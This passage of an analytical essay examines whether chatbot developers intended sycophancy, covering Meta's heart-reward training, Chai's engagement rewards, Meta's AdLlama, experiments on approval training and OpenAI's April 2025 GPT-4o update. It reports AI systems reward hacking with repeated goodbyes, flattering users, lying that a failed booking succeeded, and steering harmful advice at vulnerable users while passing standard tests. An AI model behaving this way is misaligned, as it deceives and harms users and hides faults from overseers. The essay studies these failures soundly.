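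These findings rule out the second developer in the table, which wrongly thinks its signal tracks usefulness. Han and colleagues knew that hearts mostly measured something other than usefulness and planned to compensate with other signals, so they are closest to the third developer. Their record doesn't show that they wanted flattery, because a cheerful chatbot can still correct people and they report no measure of how often theirs agreed with users' false claims.

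### The weights and the live test

The team trained three versions of the chatbot from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward had a weight of 0.3. The reward for hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" version. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights controlled how much each task influenced the shared model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the one that the relevant reward model scored highest, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.

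Meta then assigned users at random to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate offline tests, in which reward models or other automatic checks scored responses to fixed sets of prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts (live) | – | +9.7% | +28% |
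| Helpfulness score (offline) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations (offline) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise took hearts from about 1,000 to about 1,280 per million responses. Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. They call these losses predictable, because training effort that goes into earning hearts is not available for the other goals. Yet their introduction describes a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which their results for the aggressive version don't support. A judge who had only the introduction would think that the model had gained hearts without getting worse at anything else.

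Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version, which they thought struck a healthy balance between helpfulness and hearts. This preference implies a rough exchange rate. Let $k$ be the number of percentage points of extra hearts that would make up for losing one percentage point of helpfulness. Someone who prefers the moderate version to the baseline must think that 9.7 points of hearts are worth more than 4 points of helpfulness:

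$$9.7-4k>0,\quad\text{so}\quad k<2.4.$$

Someone who also prefers it to the aggressive version must think that a further 18.3 points of hearts are not worth a further 12 points of helpfulness:

$$9.7-4k>28-16k,\quad\text{so}\quad k>1.5.$$

They accepted a deal that paid about 2.4 points of hearts per point of helpfulness and turned down one that paid about 1.5.

These numbers should not be taken too seriously. Unlike hearts, which users give, the helpfulness score is the output of a reward model and has no natural zero. The reward model was trained on pairs of responses, and only the difference between two scores affects which response it ranks higher. Adding 10 to every score would leave its rankings unchanged but shrink the moderate version's loss from over 4% to 0.6%. The moderate version's gain is also uncertain. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%,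 and it treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many. If the true gain were near the bottom of that range, the first step would have added only 0.2 points of hearts per point of helpfulness lost and the second more than 2, so no single value of $k$ would make the moderate version the best choice.

Safety violations also rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version, so the gain in hearts had to outweigh that loss too. The aggressive version had begun to end conversations for no reason, which would have counted against it however much hearts were valued. Han and colleagues state a preference in a research paper, but they don't say that Meta released the moderate version. The managers who decide on releases may weigh hearts against such losses differently, or not at all.

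Despite these objections, we can still draw the weaker conclusion that the engineers thought some loss of measured helpfulness and some extra safety violations were acceptable in exchange for more hearts, but only up to a limit. Even this doesn't show that they were willing to make users worse off. The helpfulness reward came from the judgments of expert annotators, and the engineers had argued from the start that such annotators may not represent users. If they believed that hearts captured something valuable to users that the annotators missed, they may have thought the moderate version was better for users overall.

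### Which effects counted as faults

Training on hearts changed the chatbot in two noticeable ways, which Han and colleagues judged very differently. One was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, with more exclamation marks. They present this as the main way the method worked and suggest that it contributed to greater engagement. The gains in hearts were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

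The chatbot also kept saying goodbye. Users often heart a message at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts learned to end conversations, and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, the aggressive version responded to a user's gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual term for scoring well on a training signal in a way its designers didn't want.

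P[Love] could not distinguish between the two changes. Both were ways to earn more hearts, so neither was a malfunction by the reward's own standard. The engineers drew the distinction, so the label "reward hacking" is evidence of what they wanted.

They gave two reasons for using it. They said the chatbot was exploiting surface features that went with positive feedback instead of improving its responses, and they worried that the goodbyes might please users in the short term at the expense of long-term engagement. (They wrote "at the benefit of", evidently a slip.) The first reason would also apply to much of the cheerfulness, since exclamation marks are a surface feature. The second reason better fits how they sorted the effects, because they expected the tone to help engagement and the goodbyes to harm it.

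Han and colleagues seem to have cared about more than engagement. A chatbot that says goodbye to someone who wants to keep talking is failing that person, whatever the effect on the company's traffic. They also refer to "friendliness hacks" in general as a limit on how far they would pursue hearts, so they didn't welcome every kind of friendliness. They suggested rewarding hearts only when a response also scored highly for helpfulness, which a team interested purely in traffic would not propose.

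The engineers' labels could also have been stricter. The share of responses containing "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate version, from 0.72% to 2.0%, but they recorded no visible reward hacking there because they didn't see the repetition they saw in the aggressive version. Some of the extra goodbyes may have been appropriate. If not, the engineers were tolerating a small amount of a behaviour they called a fault in larger amounts.

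In the terms of the previous section, the engineers aimed at the cheerful tone, since they chose hearts partly because positive responses received them, and then used P[Love] expecting it to improve tone. They accepted the loss of helpfulness, at least up to the moderate version's level. The repeated goodbyes are less clear, because Han and colleagues had found that P[Love] gave high scores to farewells but don't say they expected the chatbot to start saying goodbye on every turn. If Meta ever claimed that it hadn't intended the goodbyes, this record would offer some support, but it would be strong evidence against a similar claim about the exclamation marks.

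### Openly commercial targets

Some developers state a commercial goal outright. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its researchers wrote in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) that engagement and entertainment were the critical properties to optimise in a social chatbot. They described retention as the overall measure that commercial entities often aim for.

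Irvine and colleagues took GPT-J, an openly available 6-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model to predict, for example, whether a user would reply to a message. For each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. The engagement signal trained only the reward model, not the chatbot, but it still determined which of the drafts users saw. They report that average conversation length increased by up to 70%.

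They also ran a thirty-day trial of three reward models, each with its own group of new users. The first predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
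| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back. In later experiments Irvine and colleagues used the combined signal, which gave up about 7 points of conversation length compared with the first but gained 18 points of retention. That choice fits their statement that retention is the overall measure. (The choice between the combined signal and the second is less revealing, because their retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way.)

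Chai's researchers said that their goal was engagement, so readers needn't infer it from their choices, and the researchers could hardly deny it later. Their statement is weaker evidence of whether they intended any particular behaviour, because they didn't specify what an engaging reply should contain and had the reward model learn this from the data. If the reward model had favoured flattery, whether the researchers intended that would still depend on whether they had noticed it. They also believed that people talk for longer when they are enjoying themselves, so they thought the commercial goal and the user's interest mostly coincided.

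Advertising is an even clearer case, because everyone involved knows what an advertisement is for. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisers' text so that more people would click. Advertisers had often tested several wordings of an advertisement while keeping the picture and the audience the same. Jiang and colleagues used these tests to train a reward model that predicts which wording gets more clicks per view, then trained AdLlama to score well on it. In a ten-week trial in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, those with AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3% of views, compared with about 3.1% for those with an earlier model, a relative increase of 6.7%. The advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their advertisements, which suggests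 that they liked its proposals.

Jiang and colleagues explain in a footnote that clicks usually stand in for purchases, the true goal, and that they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. Anyone who inferred from the reward alone that Meta wanted clicks for their own sake would be wrong, even though this is one of the most openly commercial training signals.

The formula that they used to train AdLlama also contains evidence about side effects. It rewards a text $y$, written in response to an original advertisement $x$, according to

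$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y).$$

Here $r$ is the predicted appeal of the text, and the KL term is again the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The last term penalises long texts, and Jiang and colleagues added it because the model tended to raise its score by writing too much. A penalty added for this reason is about the clearest evidence a reward can provide that its designers weren't aiming at a result.

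The formula has no term for exaggeration. Jiang and colleagues list other qualities that a future version might balance against clicks, including creativity and following an advertiser's instructions about tone, but not accuracy. If AdLlama turned out to exaggerate, the omission could mean that they hadn't thought of the problem, that they knew about it and didn't mind, or that they were relying on advertisers, who have to select each text before it runs, to reject false claims.

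## Checking that the signal produced the behaviour

A developer's choice of training signal says something about its chatbot's flattery only if the signal produced some of it. Suppose the update that took the invented chatbot from 20% agreement with false claims to 45% added a thumbs-up signal and also a new set of example conversations. The developer then trains another version with the new examples but without the signal, and that version agrees with 40% of false claims. The signal accounts for only 5 of the 25 points, and anyone who wants to know why the chatbot became so agreeable should ask mainly about the examples. (The split isn't always this clean, because a signal may have an effect only in combination with particular examples.)

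Outsiders can rarely run this comparison on a commercial model, so they rely on experiments with other models. Some of these show that training on approval can produce flattery, but in others models became flattering without it.

### What training on approval can do

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, a second language model generated the ratings those users might give, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until its ratings stopped improving.

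They did this in four settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
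| Advice about a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The user taking the risk and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had shown little of this harmful behaviour, apart from some bad advice and a good deal of political agreement. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

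At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. When only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background descriptions, such as signs that a user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

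Standard tests for sycophancy mostly missed the change because they average a model's behaviour over general prompts, which seldom contain the cues that trigger the harmful responses. Scores often stayed flat even when every user in training had rewarded bad behaviour, and when only 2% had, the scores matched the original model's. A developer relying on these tests would have seen rising ratings and no increase in measured sycophancy. The developer could have learned more by reading the training conversations, since another language model that checked them recognised the blatant cases, such as encouraging drug use.

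Using that model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but it led the booking chatbot to lie less and steer users away from booking instead. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

The experiment was limited because its users were simulated and the researchers wrote the situations to contain temptations. The main model was also small, although Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters became more harmful too. Commercial developers combine approval with other rewards, which may limit its effects better than the added safety examples did. Williams and colleagues reply that their result doesn't depend on most real users rating like the simulated ones, since a small minority would be enough. That is a good reason to think approval training could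 produce such behaviour in a commercial chatbot, but we can't infer from it whether any particular chatbot was affected this way.

### Whether real users reward flattery

Much of the evidence about real people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models more than 11,000 prompts: requests for advice, statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, and Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since it is about the average of the figures for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47), and the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated for that set. The figure was 50% in the 2025 preprint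 of the same title.

These rates show that released models affirm users a great deal. To find out whether people like this, Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with 2,405 participants. Some read an AI's verdict on an imaginary conflict, and 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who got affirming responses rated them 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the AI 6–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return. They also became surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

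These experiments, however, compared a flattering chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly. There was no neutral version, and a tactful correction might have scored better than a condemnation. Participants also only said whether they would come back, which is weaker evidence than actual return visits.

If users of a commercial chatbot rate responses in the same way, flattering responses will get a disproportionate share of thumbs-ups, and a reward model trained on those ratings will learn to score flattery highly. Timing makes this worse because, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, people rate advice before they can know whether it helped.

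Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will turn such a preference into behaviour. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) What matters is whether, among the responses the model already gives, those that endorse the user's belief earn a higher reward on average. In the simplest case, a share $p$ of a model's responses to a prompt agree with the user, and these score $g$ higher on average than the rest. A small amount of training then changes the share by about

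$$\Delta p\approx\eta\,p(1-p)\,g,$$

where $\eta$ measures how much training there has been. If the developer combines several signals, $g$ is the weighted sum of their separate gaps. For example, if approval scores agreement 0.5 higher and accuracy scores it 0.2 lower, agreement will increase once approval has more than two fifths of accuracy's weight.

The formula also shows why earlier training matters. If the model never agrees with a false claim, $p$ is zero and the approval signal has nothing to amplify. The signal has much more to amplify if the model already agrees fairly often.

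The size of $g$ depends on who is rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. They conclude that people's preferences are a weaker source of sycophancy than many researchers assume.

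Their figures for wrong claims are less reassuring. When users made unfounded moral claims, the margin in favour of agreeable responses was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' responses. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study people's differing values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena visitors may vote for whatever they like, while the other raters may be thinking about values. A thumbs-up button is closer to Arena in this respect, so a developer that uses one shouldn't take reassurance from a low average across datasets.

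*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built models to predict several reactions from live users, including thumbs-ups, but found the reactions noisy even after extensive filtering. For the reward, it relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. It used only two of the predictions, whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, to help choose responses to train on.

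### Where open models learned it

Few outsiders can check a commercial model at each stage of training, but some developers publish copies of their models from every stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued against it. Another measured agreement with users' opinions, and the last measured how far the model protected users' self-image when giving advice. Averaging the three models' scores gives:

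| Test | After pre-training | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the model fine-tuned on examples already had at least 92% of the score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. The average change over all nine was about a quarter of a percentage point.

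The 92% slightly understates the importance of preference training. The lowest ratio came from Tülu 3, whose agreement with opinions was 72.1% after pre-training, 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training. Preference training therefore produced 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained since pre-training, or more than a third. OLMo 3 is a different kind of exception. Its agreement with opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check, although that reward gave no obvious reason to expect an increase.

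To see what the models might have learned from, Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Fine-tuning examples and preference data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning sets, and many of the top-scoring sets contained descriptions of named people and words like "glad" and "fun". This evidence is only suggestive, because a dataset can activate the pattern without teaching the behaviour, and artificially strengthening the pattern hardly made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Preference training also favoured the pattern, since preferred responses activated it more than rejected ones in all three models' preference data.

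Which training stage is responsible also depends on the behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from different stages of training. A suggested answer in the prompt swayed even the models that had only been pre-trained, and it swayed them more when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when the user merely objected to an answer they had already given, those models mostly kept it, whereas every model with later training changed its answer more often.

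That seems to contradict the first row of the table, where pre-trained models gave way most, but the tests were different. Yao and colleagues used only "I don't think that's right", while Yang and colleagues used a series of rebuttals that later added reasons and citations. A finding that "sycophancy" begins in pre-training can therefore apply to one behaviour but not another.

### Whose decision was it?

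Yang and colleagues conclude that if models learn most of their sycophancy from pre-training text and example conversations, the blame should shift from users towards the developers who chose the data. The usual explanation, that people prefer sycophancy and training passes the preference on, places the blame on users. Yang and colleagues add that developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement, while users bear most of the risk.

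This overstates the contrast, because training on users' preferences is also a developer's decision. The finding changes which decision deserves scrutiny, and it may make intent harder to establish. A developer that trains on thumbs-up ratings has at least chosen a measure of approval, but one that fine-tunes on cheerful conversations may have picked them because they were well written.

The choice of models also limits the inference. All three were small and open, and none was trained on a reward from live users' reactions, so the results can't show how much such a reward would add. Many of the fine-tuning examples were written by commercial models that had been through preference training, so some of the flattery in the examples may have come indirectly from people's preferences. A company can also use approval directly at the fine-tuning stage, as Meta did when it used predicted thumbs-ups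 to choose training examples. A comparison of training stages would then attribute the result to fine-tuning, even though a user-approval signal had selected the examples.

A more direct way to find out what a reward does is to change only the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose rewards came from another language model following a written grading guide. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had Claude write one guide that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that avoided correcting users even when the users were factually wrong.

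After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite. The gap had been only 0.3 points after 10 steps. Since only the guide differed, this is good evidence that the reward caused the gap. However, the 3-point gap is small compared with the 37.9% rate for a model trained with a neutral guide. The 20 values were also deliberately chosen to be unfavourable, and values chosen at random moved sycophancy in both directions.

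The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, small open models had most of their sycophancy before the reward was changed, and changing it moved sycophancy by a few points. Williams and colleagues got much larger effects by using ratings as the main training signal in settings where bad behaviour earned higher ratings. For a commercial developer that trains on thumbs-up ratings, the effect could fall anywhere between these results, depending on how heavily it weights the ratings and how its users rate responses.

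### A harmless aim can bring flattery with it

Developers can also produce flattery by training a model for a different trait. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, including a version of GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses. This training used no ratings or rewards.

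The warm models' error rate was an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief along with the question. The warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm such beliefs, especially when the user also expressed sadness.

To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Depending on the model and the test, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The warm models had not generally lost ability either, since all but one did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Warmth is the most likely explanation, though warm and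 cold responses may also differ in other ways.

A developer that did this would have intended warmth but also produced sycophancy. This resembles the closeness problem, although warmth and sycophancy are probably easier to separate than dismembering a man and killing him. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses, but say that nobody yet knows whether this would preserve both qualities. They also can't rule out human approval as an earlier cause. All five models had already been trained, and if human raters rewarded warmth over correctness during that training, the fine-tuning may have amplified what the models had already learned.

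Sometimes the cause lies outside training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message, much as a chatbot's memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, more than twice the gap between their opposing grading guides. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and a profile of a different person made little difference. If a company launches a memory feature in the same week as a new model, users may blame the model's training for behaviour the feature caused.

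### How to test the link

Someone with access to a developer's models and records can check whether a signal produced a behaviour in four ways.

1. Compare versions trained with and without the signal. They should share the same starting model, examples and other rewards, and testers should give them the same instructions and user profiles. The test prompts should resemble the conversations that supplied the ratings, or a behaviour aimed at 2% of users will go unnoticed. Repeating the training helps to show whether a small difference is chance.

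2. Vary the signal's weight. If the behaviour becomes more common as the weight increases, as goodbyes did when Meta gave more weight to hearts, the signal is probably contributing. A behaviour that stops increasing at high weights may simply have reached its limit, so it is worth testing some low weights as well.

3. Test earlier checkpoints for exactly the behaviour at issue. If it was already there before the signal came in, the signal can only have amplified it. Testers should also measure how confident each checkpoint was in its original answers. Yao and colleagues point out that a model can change its answers less often because it has become more confident, even though users' claims influence it just as much.

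4. Inspect the data. For a user-approval signal, the most useful comparison is between the ratings of responses that agree with a false claim and those that correct it. For fine-tuning examples, one should find out who or what wrote them and how the developer selected them. Reading the highest-rated conversations may reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

An outsider usually has only the versions of a chatbot from before and after an update. Comparing them can show that the update changed the chatbot's behaviour, but if the developer changed several things at once, the comparison can't show which one was responsible.

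## What the developer knew at release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made several changes to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI may have accepted the flattery or failed to foresee it, depending on what its staff knew before the release.

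The two main accounts of what OpenAI knew at release are its own, published on 2 May 2025, and a New York Times investigation from that November. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI had an interest in making its mistake look innocent, but it also admitted to overruling its own testers, which it had little reason to invent. The employees already knew the decision had gone badly when they were interviewed, and hindsight can make earlier warnings seem clearer than they were.

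### Warnings before 2025

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Cotra warned that training on human approval could produce "sycophants". Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. A candidate who only wants to keep the child happy for now may interview as well as one who would look after the company. Similarly, people rating a model will sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good, and the model may learn to seek approval by any means. Cotra was mostly worried about much more powerful systems, such as an AI financial adviser that puts its clients' money into Ponzi schemes.

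In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed a test for sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the test as a set of multiple-choice questions in which users first introduce themselves as holding some view, for instance about politics or philosophy. A sycophantic model picks the answer that matches that view.

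Sharma and colleagues then tested five commercial assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in more realistic conversations. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A user's suggestion of a wrong answer affected all five assistants, though it affected GPT-4 the least.

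To find out why, they analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from which people had chosen the one they preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. When they trained a model on a reward learned partly from such choices, some kinds of sycophancy increased. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses reduced other kinds. An engineer who read this paper would have expected training on approval to encourage some sycophancy, but couldn't have predicted how much.

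Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff became worried about Replika, an app whose users were growing attached to chatbot companions built on its technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Some thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

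Krueger told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This supports the claim that people at OpenAI had recognised the danger of training for engagement years before it trained this version of GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the people who approved the April update expected it to cause harm.

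By February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models included "Don't be sycophantic". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this among the rules that apply unless a user asks for something else. OpenAI had therefore publicly identified sycophancy as a fault before the April update.

A more specific warning came in March 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a burst of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior staff and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails drew the company's attention to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". The emails were a reason to check the next version, although they concerned versions already in use and so couldn't show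 that the next one would be worse.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers typically test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model for launch. The April adjustments were meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and feedback. They included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

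By OpenAI's account, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it hasn't said what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose the old rewards score frank answers 0.2 points higher than agreeable ones on average, and each of three changes moves this margin 0.08 points towards agreement. With any one change, frank answers still lead by 0.12, and with any two they lead by 0.04. With all three, agreeable answers lead:

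$$0.2-3(0.08)=-0.04.$$

Training that used to make the model franker now makes it more agreeable. Engineers who tested each change alone could have missed this shift, which supports OpenAI's claim that it didn't see the problem coming. But OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, so this explains only why the separate tests could have missed the problem.

It is unclear how new the ratings were as a training signal. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had "introduced" an additional reward. A few days earlier, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how it teaches models to apply its rules, and blamed the update for focusing too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These statements are compatible if OpenAI had previously used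 the ratings in some other way, such as to choose examples for fine-tuning. In that case, its engineers could have learned from their own results what the ratings encouraged, rather than having to rely on published research.

It is similarly unclear whether engineers already knew that the primary reward was restraining sycophancy. If they did, they had a strong reason to test for sycophancy after adding signals that might compete with that reward. OpenAI wrote its explanation after investigating what had gone wrong, and may have discovered the reward's effect only then.

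### How the new version won

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial, because researchers who were used to judging a system by how impressive it was didn't see why usage mattered.

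OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Meta's engineers similarly treated retention as evidence of satisfaction. OpenAI had some evidence against this assumption. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since people who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often, but the finding still made frequent use a poor sign that someone was doing well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say whether the people who approved the April launch knew about it.

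According to the same reporting, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests with users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This procedure could easily have selected a flattering model without anyone wanting one. OpenAI says that it had no deployment test for sycophancy, and that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A candidate could therefore reach the A/B test however much it flattered people. If users liked the flattery, it would have improved the candidate's A/B results. OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show how sycophantic the model was.

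Neither account reports that anyone worked out why HH brought people back, and this is the most important missing fact for deciding whether OpenAI intended the model to flatter users. From the overall figures alone, the people who chose HH could have believed that users were returning for better answers, since the update was also supposed to be better at science and coding.

### What the testers noticed

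Before a launch, OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to spend time talking to the new model, in sessions staff call "vibe checks". According to both accounts, people doing this work were uneasy about the update and the company launched it anyway, but the accounts describe the unease differently.

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Who was uneasy | Some expert testers | Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone |
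| What bothered them | The model "felt" slightly off, and its tone and style had changed | It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users with over-the-top language |
| Whether they raised sycophancy | Hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it | The team created a Slack channel to discuss it |
| What the live test showed | Users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred its responses and came back daily more often |

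OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". This could mean that the testers, who were best placed to notice the problem, missed it or gave it another name. It could also mean that nobody had told them to look for it, even though OpenAI's own rules prohibited it. The rest of the sentence fits the first reading better, because OpenAI explains there that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

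The Slack channel is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's version, but not impossible. Three employees told the reporters about it, and according to the story, it was created before the launch. A Slack discussion may not count as a formal test finding, so OpenAI's sentence could be literally true even if the team had been talking about sycophancy for days. The two accounts may also describe the same complaint in different words, since a tester who noticed over-the-top praise could have reported it as a change of tone without flagging "sycophancy".

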